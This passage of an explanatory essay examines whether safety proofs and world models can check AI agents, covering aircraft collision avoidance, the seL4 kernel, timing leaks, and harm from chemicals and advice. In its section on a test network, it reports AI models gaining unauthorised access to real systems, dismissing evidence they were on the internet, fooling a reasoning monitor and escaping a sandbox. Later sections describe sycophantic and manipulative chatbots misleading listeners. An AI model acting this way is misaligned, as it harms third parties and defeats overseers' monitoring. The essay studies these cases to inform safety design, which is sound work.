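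With this test, the number of failures fell to between 32 million and 899 million, at most 0.14 per cent of the full set of states. The remaining failures are more worrying because they are possible points of no return. In one, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher and coming down faster. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. Even the strongest descent that ACAS X can order is slower than the intruder's, so the pilot can't escape by descending, and by the time a second advisory takes effect it is too late to climb. An initial advisory of "Do Not Descend" would have been safeable.

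### Checking only for a way back

The team also discussed with the designers whether ACAS X could check each advisory in flight and replace any that was outside its safe region. This resembles the two-controller design Ammann described, in which a trusted backup takes over before an advanced controller goes too far. One such design, Auto GCAS, is already used to stop fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

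*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which even the backup controller can be unreliable. The system always stores a plan, which is a sequence of commands that keeps it safe forever if it repeats the last command after reaching the end. The advanced controller proposes a single command, and the backup controller builds a new plan that begins with it. A checker then uses a model of the system to test whether the new plan is safe under every disturbance the model allows. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, or the checker runs out of time, the system continues with the old plan.

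The safety proof is short. The system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one, whatever the two controllers propose. In a simulation with 15 F-16 aircraft, neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands flew all the aircraft across a circle without a collision. The aircraft ended up moving as if around a roundabout.

"Whatever the controllers propose" covers only commands in the model, and the checker needs a model of what each command does, so this is less coverage than an open-ended agent seems to need. The method also requires a safe fallback, as Ammann's design does. A group of aircraft can fly in separate circles, but an agent that has taken an irreversible action may have no safe fallback.

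### The same proof for neural networks

The safe regions don't depend on how ACAS X chooses its advisories, so researchers can reuse them to check other systems. Engineers have tried, for example, to compress the full ACAS X table into neural networks because it is too large for the computers in most aircraft. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) checked whether such a network's advisories always stay within limits already proved safe. In some scenarios they did, which proved the network safe for unlimited time. In others, the method produced a complete list of the regions where the network failed.

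Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compressed the tables for simplified versions of ACAS X into a network and a small table of corrections. In the best designs, the network alone reproduced at least 97 per cent of the original table. The corrections fixed the rest, so the compressed system is guaranteed to match the original at every grid point. It will therefore also reproduce any bad advisory in the original, like the "Do Not Climb" above.

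*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes 45 small collision avoidance networks among its test problems. The competition allows 116 seconds for each of 186 checks, some of which took days or never finished when researchers first attempted them. But these checks cover only which advisory a network gives for a range of inputs. Teuber and colleagues point out that such checks can't prove the aircraft is safe, because they leave out how it moves.

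Engineers also have to update proofs when a design changes. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) presents a way to transfer a safety proof to a modified system by proving only that the modification preserves safety. The ACAS X theorem is one of its case studies. The method makes a proof less work to maintain, but it doesn't extend the proof to kinds of action that the original model lacked.

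### A few physical variables

The narrowing reply works here because the pilot can affect whether the aircraft collides only by changing its motion. Fear, habit or a misheard word may change how the pilot uses the controls, but the controls can accelerate the aircraft only so much. Engineers can therefore put limits on a few physical quantities and ignore whatever influences them. The forum critic's worry about intermediate variables has little force when they can affect the outcome only through one variable with a known limit.

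An open-ended agent could cause the same accident in other ways. It might send a false altitude to the aircraft's receivers, persuade the pilot by radio to ignore the advisory, or fly a drone up from below. The false altitude would violate the proof's assumption about sensors, the radio call would violate its assumption about compliance, and the drone would add a second intruder to a proof that covers only one. A model for this agent would have to include radio equipment and what pilots believe, even though the predicate is still the same puck, 500 feet by 100.

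The proof also covers only one kind of accident, a collision with the intruder. A descent that avoids the intruder satisfies the predicate even if the aircraft then hits a hillside. ACAS X discourages descents near the ground by making a separate adjustment to the scores, but the comparison with the safe regions left out that adjustment. Engineers could add the ground to the model fairly easily, because they would need only a terrain map and the aircraft's height above the ground. Adding an agent that can talk to the pilot would be much harder, because no known limit on what a pilot might do after a conversation is nearly as reliable as the limit on how fast an aircraft can climb.

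## Computer security: any program, and flaws nobody knows about

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, used an example to question Dalrymple's plan for a model of the world. Suppose the only guarantee people want about an AI agent on their computer is that the screen correctly shows which programs are running. The agent might tamper with the display by exploiting an undiscovered software flaw. Roger asked whether the model would have to include every such flaw, or whether someone would have to prove all the software and hardware correct. If computers proven correct cost much more than ordinary ones, he argued, that would count against Dalrymple's belief that the whole project would be cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider.

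This case is awkward for the narrowing reply because, even with a very narrow safety predicate, the model seems to require facts that nobody has.

### Rejecting what the model cannot clear

Roger himself suggested one solution, in which a simple, cautious model would report a possible exploit whenever the agent did something outside a small set of well-understood actions. Another participant replied that this was close to the idea. During training, the agent would lose reward for any action the model could not clear with high confidence, so it would learn to prefer simple actions that are easy to check. The model would then need no list of flaws. It could clear a short program that only sorts a list of numbers, and block a request to open a file in a word processor with millions of lines of code.

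Roger had assumed that the check would apply to states of the computer. If the agent may do anything next, a state is safe only if no action could exploit a flaw in the computer. Checking a state together with one proposed action is easier, because people only have to show that this action is very unlikely to exploit a flaw. Similarly, to show that nobody could break into a house, you would have to examine every door and window, but to show that the postman didn't break in, you only need to know that he put a letter through the letterbox.

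The letter might still do harm later, if someone inside reads it and follows bad instructions. An agent can likewise save a file that does nothing until another program opens it. The check therefore has to follow the file's effects through every program that might later use it, so the advantage is smaller than it first appears.

Roger mainly doubted whether enough useful work would pass. He guessed that no foreseeable method could clear an agent's actions with few enough false alarms to compete with ordinary computing. He had chosen the screen because it was a very minimal guarantee, and he would have been surprised if people soon got even that much for an agent that did anything useful. The other participant agreed that nobody knew how much people could ask of an AI under such a check.

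For an ordinary computer, Roger's doubt seems justified. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) notes that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and that a common rule of thumb is one to three bugs per thousand lines. By that rule, a system with 30 million lines would have 30,000 to 90,000 bugs. Most are probably useless to an attacker, but nobody knows which ones. Since almost every program relies on the operating system, a cautious model would have to block almost everything, as the forum critic had warned. The alternative is to build a computer with fewer possible flaws for the model to account for.

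### A kernel that confines any program

Gernot Heiser helped develop seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness. The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. seL4's designers made it as small as they could, about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs.

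The central proof shows that the kernel's code does what its specification describes and nothing else. Further proofs show that the kernel can enforce three security properties. Integrity means a program can't change data without authorisation, and confidentiality means it can't learn other programs' information without authorisation. Availability means a program can't interfere with other programs' access to resources. For example, when a program requests that the kernel create something, it has to supply the memory from its own share, so it can't use up other programs' memory.

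These proofs cover programs that nobody has written yet. For integrity, the reasoning is roughly as follows.

1. A program can run ordinary instructions on its own memory, or it can make one of a fixed set of requests to the kernel.
2. The hardware, as the kernel has set it up, stops the program from reaching any other memory directly.
3. Whatever the request, and whatever valid state the kernel is in, the kernel makes only changes that the existing permissions allow, and it ends in another valid state.
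4. So no sequence of instructions and requests, however long, lets the program change anything that the permissions protect.

Nobody has to know what the program is for or whether its author was hostile. The agent can take an unlimited number of actions, but they can affect the rest of the computer only through a small interface, much as a pilot's decisions can affect whether there is a collision only through the aircraft's motion.

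The permissions, called capabilities, each give a program particular rights over one object, such as a block of memory or a channel to another program. A program can pass on the same rights or fewer, and the owner of a capability can cancel it. Engineers can therefore use the capabilities to work out the most that each program could ever do. RISC-V International, which maintains a widely used processor design, explains that the integrity proof also limits which memory each program could read, though this alone isn't enough to keep secrets from leaking.

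The first correctness proof took 11 person-years. It used 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code, and the full collection of proofs has since grown to well over a million lines. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification, so a kernel with a specification ten times as large would have taken 1,100 person-years. Dividing a system into separate modules can reduce the effort, but the parts of a minimal kernel depend on each other too much for that. Ammann's rewriting of Dalrymple's thesis, which made cybersecurity ARIA's first focus, rests partly on the hope that AI will greatly reduce the effort such proofs take.

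According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in seL4's verified code since its proof was finished in 2009. In that time, people have found small defects in every kind of code that the proofs leave out. The Foundation promotes seL4, but outsiders have tested it too. At the DEF CON security conference in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited people to try to take over a drone that ran on seL4, and nobody succeeded.

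### Back to the screen

Suppose that Roger's computer runs seL4, and that neither the agent nor any program it can influence has a capability for the screen's memory. If the proof's assumptions hold, nothing the agent writes can change the picture on the screen. A complete copy of Linux, with all its undiscovered flaws, could run beside the display software in a separate compartment. The engineers would not need to know what the flaws are, because the proof covers anything Linux's capabilities permit it to do. This sound over-approximation accounts for undiscovered flaws, at least in software inside the compartment.

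It also partly answers the complaint about useful work. An agent can write and run any program in its compartment without causing false alarms. But most useful work eventually affects something outside, such as a customer's account or a shared document. The agent needs a capability to make that change, and the integrity proof doesn't establish whether the change is good or bad.

Even a protected picture can be wrong if there is an error in the program that lists the running software or in the graphics driver. Heiser describes a design for a shop till that reuses a Linux graphics driver, but he warns against reusing such drivers for safety-critical devices. Drivers written from scratch can be much smaller. In LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, one network driver has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775.

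Heiser expects the verification of LionsOS to be complete in 2027. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes one remaining difficulty. Proofs about programs outside the kernel assume that requests to the kernel work in a certain way, and someone has to derive those assumptions from the kernel's own specification. When a request makes one program wait for another, many unrelated things can happen before the first program resumes. As far as Sison knows, nobody has worked out how to verify such requests. So in 2026, Roger's minimal guarantee still looked difficult to prove from end to end, even on one of the best foundations available.

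### What someone still has to get right

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs. On Arm processors, the proof assumes that about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code in the kernel are correct. About 1,200 more lines start the computer, and the proof applies only after they have finished. The hardware must also behave as the formal model predicts. On some platforms, the developers no longer have to trust the compiler, because a separate tool proves that the finished machine code matches the source.

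Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty or hostile one could overwrite the kernel, so the proof assumes that these devices are absent or behave properly, and engineers have to verify the devices' drivers. Many computers have hardware that can confine these devices, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions takes that hardware into account.

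The permissions also have to be right. If an engineer gives the agent write access to the screen by mistake, the kernel will let the agent use it. Some versions of seL4 include a verified program that sets up the permissions exactly as a written description specifies, but the description itself can still be wrong. Confidentiality also holds only between domains, which are groups of programs that run in separate time slots.

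The current proofs cover more on some processors than on others, and they apply only when the kernel runs on a single core. The seL4 Foundation's *Award-winning technology backed by ground-breaking research* reports that in 2026 the company Proofcraft finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, completing the security proofs for that design.

All this is far less than a model of the world, or even of a whole computer. But it includes some facts about a particular machine, such as which devices are plugged in, that no theorem about the kernel can establish.

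### Physical effects outside the model

Real hardware can behave in ways that the formal model leaves out. Very heavy use of some memory chips can corrupt data stored nearby, which violates the assumption that memory changes only when a program writes to it. Radiation, or running a processor faster than its design allows, can also cause errors. Heiser writes that "all bets are off" if the hardware malfunctions.

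The original seL4 verification also had "no concept of time", as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains, so it could not rule out leaks through timing. Programs often share caches, the small, fast stores where processors keep recently used data. The speed of one program can therefore depend on what another has just been doing, which can reveal a secret even if neither program reads the other's memory. The Spectre attacks used timing in this way to leak secrets across security boundaries. seL4's confidentiality theorem remained valid, but only for the channels in its model.

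In *Time Protection*, Ge (2018) proposed a remedy and built it into an experimental version of seL4. It works like an arrangement between two doctors who share a consulting room and must not learn about each other's patients. They keep their files in separate cupboards and clear the desk between sessions. Because a full desk takes longer to clear than an empty one, they also keep the room closed for the same length of time after every session. Similarly, the kernel divides some of the shared hardware between domains and resets the rest, always waiting for the longest time a reset could take.

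On the processors that Ge tested, this closed most of the leaks but not all, because software could not reset some of the hidden hardware. Other researchers later added an instruction to an open-source processor to reset such hardware. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) reports that the instruction closed every known leak of this kind on that processor and made the circuit only 0.4 per cent larger.

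Proving that the remedy works raises a problem that the braking and aircraft proofs didn't have, because a sound over-approximation can show that a system never reaches a bad state but doesn't automatically show that it keeps a secret. Suppose a specification allows a program to return any digit from 0 to 9. A program that always returns the last digit of your PIN meets the specification but leaks part of the PIN. To prove secrecy, people have to compare two runs that differ only in the secret and show that an observer would see the same thing in both.

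The original seL4 proofs dealt with this by having the specification fully determine everything an observer could see. That isn't possible for timing, because manufacturers deliberately leave the relevant details of their processors unspecified. Buckley and colleagues say that even with those details, an exact model would be far too complex to reason about.

They replace the exact sequence of memory accesses with the set of all memory a domain might touch. If the kernel looks up one table entry, for example, the set includes the whole table. They then prove that one domain can't learn another's secrets from timing under any sequence of accesses within the set, so they don't have to know which sequence will occur. The set can be much larger than necessary as long as it stays inside the domain's own share of memory.

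This is good evidence for the narrowing reply, because the model covers timing leaks without predicting how long anything takes. But it places a strict condition on the hardware, which must let the kernel divide or reset every component whose state could affect timing. Forgetting a component would mean missing a violation.

Such a gap can stay open for years. In 2023, Buckley and colleagues' proof covered only domains that never communicate, and they had not yet connected it to the existing seL4 proofs. In 2026, Heiser still described the work on timing as in progress. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* also lists work on multi-core processors and on the existing assumptions. Sison shows that even one-way communication creates a new leak. If one program writes to shared memory and another reads it, the writer may be able to detect the read from a change in timing. Preventing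 this requires hardware that can clear selected parts of a cache.

### A test network with an open connection

A mistake about what an agent can reach may be much simpler than one about a processor. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found a fourth in August. In each test, the model had to find hidden information on another machine in a simulated network. The model was told that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the network connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither the company nor the partner that built the tests had known about the connection.

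Nobody was checking the agents' actions against a formal world model, but Anthropic relied on an informal one in which the agents could reach only the test machines. It ran the tests without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, which it considered safe only if the environment was properly contained. Because the informal model was wrong, a safety proof based on it would have been useless, like the braking proof on ice.

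In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic says it believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also concludes that the models behaved badly. They tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. Anthropic had judged the models less harshly in July, when it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure. The misconfiguration only partly explains the incidents, but it matters most for the design of a checker, because a checker has to work even when the agent behaves badly.

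A check on an agent is much weaker if it relies on the agent's own account of its environment. In a later experiment, Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have caught the incidents. They would have missed one, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic found that separate monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught these behaviours reliably.

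Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, to state clearly which systems are in scope and to monitor the model in real time.

### Three kinds of error

A valid safety proof can fail to protect people if the predicate that defines a violation leaves out something harmful. For example, an agent with permission to send email might send a customer a forged invoice. The customer loses money by paying it, but the integrity property still holds because no program has changed data without authorisation.

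The model can include an action but be wrong about its effects, so that the action has a result the model rules out. In timing leaks, for example, the model included reading memory but left out how that affects the speed of other programs.

The model's list of reachable actions can also omit something the agent can do. In the Anthropic incidents, it omitted contacting machines on the internet.

People could describe the same mistake differently. If they listed "send a message over the network" as a single action, the open connection would be an unexpected effect of it. The distinction is still useful because different checks find different errors. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic contrasts this with its own incidents, in which the models used a path that was already open. Testing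 the connections beforehand could have revealed the open path, but probably not the unknown flaw.

The repairs differ as well. If engineers suspect that a program has unknown flaws, they can make the model more cautious by assuming the program can do anything its connections allow. This doesn't help if they are wrong about a connection, because the model will treat anything that passes through it as impossible. A globally correct model would fix the account of effects and the list of actions but not the predicate, so a checker would predict every detail of the forged invoice and still approve it.

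The engineers who protect Roger's screen therefore have to find everything that can reach the display, but not every flaw in the software around it. On a small, fixed machine they can find all of it by inspection, provided nobody changes the machine afterwards.

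## Harm to people: when the safety question itself needs a large model

"Nobody comes to harm" is a shorter predicate than the one about aircraft collisions, but whether an action violates it can depend on people's bodies, beliefs and decisions. These are the hardest cases for the narrowing reply because nobody has a list of everything that can hurt a person, whereas engineers can list everything that can write to a computer screen.

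### Is it harmful to swallow?

Skalse's example for the narrowing reply was a detailed model of the human body that could show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. Skalse accepted that current tools can't do this, and that people couldn't yet reason with such a model on a large scale even if they had it. But Skalse thought AI might help them build one fairly soon. They could then use it to check an AI that develops medicines, even if the AI has a lot of information that isn't in the model, such as facts about the drug market, which don't affect what a molecule does in the liver.

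Checking whether a chemical will harm someone involves the whole body, though not most of the rest of the world. A chemical might do no harm in the stomach but break down into something that damages the kidneys. It might hurt only people who are pregnant or taking another medicine, or only after ten years. Almost anything is harmful in a large enough amount, so the check also has to specify a dose. "One tablet a day for a month does no lasting damage to a healthy adult" is much easier to check, but it doesn't cover children, sick people or anyone who takes two tablets a day.

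Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that models of this kind are far out of reach. His main example is a machine for making DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested that such a machine could come with a proof that, whatever sequence someone orders, the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit. Dickson replies that precisely predicting what a new virus will do to someone would require simulating the virus and the whole body over a number of years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single cell, chosen for its simplicity, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

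The simulation would also need to start from the right state. In 2024, Google researchers finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes, and that would describe only one person.

Hatfield-Dodds, who doubted that useful over-approximations exist, makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that if these machines had to prove DNA safe for humans, we would need something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He also thinks a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. But people who do that can also overlook a danger, and they too need to know some biology to judge the dangers they think of.

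These figures are convincing about precise prediction, but a cautious checker doesn't need it. A commenter replied to Dickson that the proposals were about narrower questions, such as whether a machine can make certain known pathogens. Answering that takes a list of the pathogens and a reliable way to recognise them, but no simulation of the human body. The list doesn't help with new threats, though, which an AI that designs molecules may well produce. Ammann's test, which checks only whether a virus could enter a human cell, would cover some of these. But as Dickson points out, a sequence can cause harm in more than one way, so passing her test would rule out only one of them.

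For chemicals, the simplest cautious rule is to allow only substances that people have long swallowed safely, in the usual amounts. The checker would need good records and very little knowledge of biology. But the rule would block every new medicine, so it would be useless for an AI whose job is to invent them.

Dickson agreed that AI would help people find proofs, but expected it to help much less with building the models until it was far more capable than human experts. AI has since advanced faster than ARIA expected, so that forecast looks less certain than it did in 2024. But better reasoning doesn't replace missing measurements, and a proof about a molecule doesn't rule out contamination in a batch of tablets.

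### Advice, and the people who hear it

Unlike a swallowed chemical, which does its harm in one person's body, advice can do harm almost anywhere. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that proving advice harmless would take a very detailed world model. Dickson thinks misinformation is probably even harder to model than dangerous DNA, because developers can't know what people will do with a chatbot's reply. Someone might post it online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so it isn't clear whose minds the model should include.

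Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a guardrail for a widely used AI has to model the human social world as well as the physical one. In his view, nobody can have a usable theory of how a large neural network behaves, because the theory would be a list of billions of connection strengths. Passing a test therefore shows little about how the network will behave in the next case, and safety has to come from something outside the network that can veto its outputs. To veto the right outputs, this guardrail must predict their consequences, many of which depend on how people behave.

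Worden is pessimistic about those predictions. Physicists can usually say where a theory applies and how uncertain its predictions are. Theories in history, psychology and economics have vaguer limits, and a good theory of human behaviour might well imply that people are unpredictable. The guardrail would also have to infer what each user thinks, including what they think about the AI, since people tend to attribute thoughts and feelings to anything that can hold a conversation. People often misjudge each other, and a program may have very little evidence about a particular user.

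He proposes a module between the user and the language model that keeps track of their "common ground", the linguists' term for facts that people in a conversation take as shared. Engineers would write the module as ordinary software so that they could prove things about it. It would translate everything the user and the language model say into facts about the physical world, the social world and people's states of mind. It would use these facts to check whether the conversation was of a kind it has a certificate for, and step in if it wasn't. For instance, it might allow only scientific research. The range of allowed conversations would start small and grow under the rule "If you don't understand it, don't let it happen".

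Worden calls the translation a challenging but not necessarily intractable research problem. But a program can understand a sentence without knowing what effects it will have. "The north bridge is open" is easy to translate, but it may be unsafe to say to someone about to drive a 30-tonne lorry across. If the rule covers effects as well as meanings, it will block most conversations, because by Worden's own account nobody understands the effects very well.

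Limiting the topics would probably help more, but that means limiting what the AI can do. The steam locomotive, Worden's example of a successful safety case, is limited in a similar way. Engineers don't have to consider what it might do in a street, in a field or on a beach, because it almost never leaves the rails.

### A listener who may do anything

Engineers didn't need to predict pilots' choices, because they had reliable limits on what pilots could do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested treating people this way too, with a nondeterministic model. Worden similarly thinks that theories of human behaviour could still be useful if they allow for a wide range of outcomes, which would make the guardrail more cautious. With speech, the guardrail can become too cautious to be useful.

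Suppose an AI advises the keeper of a dam, and the predicate is that the village downstream has flooded. The river can carry 80 cubic metres of water per second past the village without flooding it, and the gate can release 120. In the model, the keeper can respond to any message in any way.

1. Whatever the message, one response that the model allows is to open the gate fully.
2. That would flood the village.
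3. So no message passes the check, not even "Good morning".
4. Silence doesn't pass either, since the keeper might open the gate without any message.

Now suppose the builders replace the gate with one that can release at most 60 cubic metres per second. Every message then passes, including a forged order to open the gate fully. In this model, a message's safety depends only on what the listener is able to do, not on the wording, so either every message is safe or none is.

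This is a good reason to change the gate, and doing so might make the dam safe enough. But the keeper can also pass messages on. If the AI could get him to ask an engineer to put the old gate back, the model would have to include the engineer and anyone the engineer might call. For an AI that can reach anybody, the model includes people who can do great harm, so no message passes the check.

To distinguish between messages, the model has to rule out some of the keeper's responses. The builders might assume, for example, that the keeper never releases more than 80 cubic metres per second without an authorisation code. "Good morning" would then pass. But this assumption depends on the keeper's psychology, and an AI that is good at persuasion might find a way to make it false. If a lock required the code, the assumption would be about the lock instead, which is much easier to check.

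Another option is to weaken the predicate, so that a message fails only if it makes a flood more likely than silence would. This seems a more reasonable test for a message like "Good morning", but it requires comparing what the keeper does after the message with what he would have done anyway, and a list of his possible responses doesn't show that difference. The seL4 secrecy proofs had a similar difficulty, but there the engineers could solve it by controlling the hardware.

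### Rationing the words

When a critic of Ammann's essay asked for a sound over-approximation of human psychology, one reply was that people are safe from any attack that contains less than a certain amount of information. This fits Ammann's idea of limiting each answer to one bit, if the number of answers a person may get is also limited. For example, an AI conveys 10 bits when it picks one of 1,024 replies that people wrote in advance.

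The person who suggested this acknowledged that nobody knows what limit would be safe. It would probably depend on the time allowed, since 1,000 bits in a minute seem more dangerous than 1,000 in a year. The AI could also get round the limit by varying how long it takes to answer. The limit covers only information, so drugs and other physical influences on the mind would need separate checks.

A limit like this could plausibly prevent elaborate manipulation, because an AI can't tell a long, persuasive story in 10 bits. But even a one-bit answer may be fatal if a patient asks whether two medicines are safe to take together and the AI wrongly says yes. Ammann's design would also require a proof that the answer is correct, and that proof would need a model of the body that nobody has.

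### When an easier condition is good enough

The list of pathogens, the smaller gate and the limit on bits all replace the condition people care about with one that is easier to check. A substitute guarantees the real condition if every harmful action violates the substitute. The smaller gate meets this test as long as the river can carry 80 cubic metres per second and no other water reaches the village. A noise limit of 80 decibels fails it, because the limit protects people's hearing from loud sounds but not from antibiotics that damage hearing.

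A limit on dose can also meet the test. If scientists have established that nobody in a certain group comes to harm from less than 10 milligrams of a medicine a day, a checker only has to add up the doses. It doesn't need information about how the medicine works or why the doctor prescribed it. But medicines that are safe separately can be harmful together, so separate limits aren't enough unless scientists have also tested the combinations.

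Other substitutes are only correlated with safety, so their reliability depends on how hard the agent searches. Suppose an agent that sells insurance can choose from a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter blocks 99 per cent of the harmful ones and none of the others, so 10 harmful messages get through. If the agent picks at random from the rest, it picks a harmful one about once in 100,000 times.

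Suppose the harmful messages also sell the most insurance, so the agent sends one whenever it finds one. If it tries 1,000 randomly chosen messages that pass the filter, it has about a 1 per cent chance of finding a harmful one. The chance rises to about 65 per cent if it tries 100,000, and it is certain to find one if it tries them all. The filter blocks 99 per cent of harmful messages in all three cases. If it blocked all of them, the agent would find none, however long it searched.

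### A ban on falsehoods

An AI that says only true things can still give someone a false belief. Dickson argues that a real photograph or a true statement can be very misleading out of context. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) show in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that true statements can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly.

In the simulation, the listener begins with even odds on a question such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round the listener voices an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, while a sycophantic chatbot picks whatever best supports the opinion the listener has just voiced. In one version the sycophantic chatbot can make up evidence, and in another it has to report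 the evidence truthfully.

The truthful version can still mislead because it chooses which of two pieces of evidence to share. The chance that at least one of them is misleading is 1 − 0.6² = 64 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a piece picked at random. Each misleading piece multiplies the listener's odds on the false belief by 1.5, and each accurate piece divides them by 1.5. If the listener hears 12 more misleading pieces than accurate ones, the odds rise to about 130 to 1, and the listener is more than 99 per cent confident in something false.

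Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations, each of 100 rounds, for each level of sycophancy. Making the chatbot truthful reduced the number of listeners who became 99 per cent sure of the false belief. But even a truthful chatbot that was sycophantic only a tenth of the time produced significantly more of these listeners than an impartial one. Warning listeners that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped but did not solve the problem. The truthful chatbot misled the warned listeners more often than the one that made things up, probably because selected truths are harder to detect.

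The simulation uses an idealised listener, so it doesn't show how often this happens to real people. But one counterexample is enough to show that banning falsehoods doesn't guarantee that listeners avoid false beliefs.

These chatbots only try to agree with the listener. One that tried to convince the listener of the falsehood would report a misleading piece of evidence whenever it had one. With the same numbers, it would make an unsuspecting listener 99 per cent sure of it in about 43 rounds on average, without saying anything untrue.

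A rule that the chatbot must pick its evidence at random would work much better here. With the impartial chatbot, fewer than 1 per cent of listeners become 99 per cent sure of the false belief. But enforcing this rule means checking how the chatbot chose a statement, which people can't tell from the statement itself. An agent that can also decide which websites to read or which studies to pay for could bias the evidence before picking from it at random.

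### A ban on manipulative techniques

Another possible substitute is a ban on techniques such as appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well the use of such techniques predicts whether an AI changes people's minds. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the company's Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly trying to win them over to one side. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

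In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of the techniques in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to, and in 8.8 per cent otherwise. Both versions changed people's beliefs more often than the cards did, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two. In the supplement conversations, only the version told to manipulate was better than the cards at getting people to switch sides. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses the techniques doesn't consistently predict whether it succeeds.

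A changed belief isn't necessarily harmful, and some participants may have heard a good argument, so the study doesn't show that a ban would let harmful messages through. It does suggest that a checker can't predict a message's effect on people by counting these techniques. Fitting a model of listeners to data might not solve this either, because data from one country may not apply in another. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

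A ban could still be worthwhile if manipulation is wrong even when it fails, as Akbulut and colleagues believe, because it is an attempt to bypass someone's ability to reason. For people who agree, the ban matters even if breaking it doesn't predict any further harm. The checker can then ignore most of what happens after the message, but it still needs some facts about the world. For example, if an airline's agent writes "only two seats left", the checker needs to know how many seats are left to tell whether the agent is creating false urgency.

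## Bounding the probability of harm for each proposed action

A checker could block any action whose probability of causing harm is above a chosen limit, instead of using a list of banned techniques or substances. Nobody knows which model of the world is right, so the exact probability is unknown. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a number that is very unlikely to be below the true probability. They treat harm as a yes-or-no event and mostly leave its definition open, though harm to people is hard to define.

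### A committee with one correct member

They compare the problem to a committee whose members have different theories about the world, all of which fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its predictions, the others can outvote the member who correctly predicts harm. The highest prediction, which Dalrymple's original plan would have used, can't be lower than the correct member's. In practice some theories fit the data better than others, so the committee should ignore the very implausible ones.

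The symbol τ stands for a theory, or hypothesis, and τ* for the true one. Each hypothesis gives a probability to everything the system might observe. Its prior, P(τ), is its weight before any data. Its posterior, P(τ | *D*), is its weight after the data *D*, and is proportional to the prior times the probability that τ gave to the data. If there are only two hypotheses, with equal priors, and one gave the data four times the probability that the other did, their posteriors are 80 and 20 per cent. Each hypothesis also predicts a probability of harm, P(*H* = 1 | *x*, τ, *D*), where the context *x* is the current situation together with the proposed action, and *H* = 1 means that harm occurs.

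The simpler theorem is for independent data, where each observation comes from the same source and doesn't affect the others. It assumes that the hypotheses are all different, that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that τ* is among them with a prior above zero. Let τ′ be the hypothesis for which the posterior times the predicted probability of harm is largest. After enough observations,

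P(*H* = 1 | *x*, τ*, *D*) ≤ P(*H* = 1 | *x*, τ′, *D*).

The proof starts from the fact that, with enough data, τ* has the highest posterior. The product for τ′ is at least as large as the product for τ*, but the posterior of τ′ is no larger, so the probability of harm under τ′ can't be smaller than under τ*. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed.

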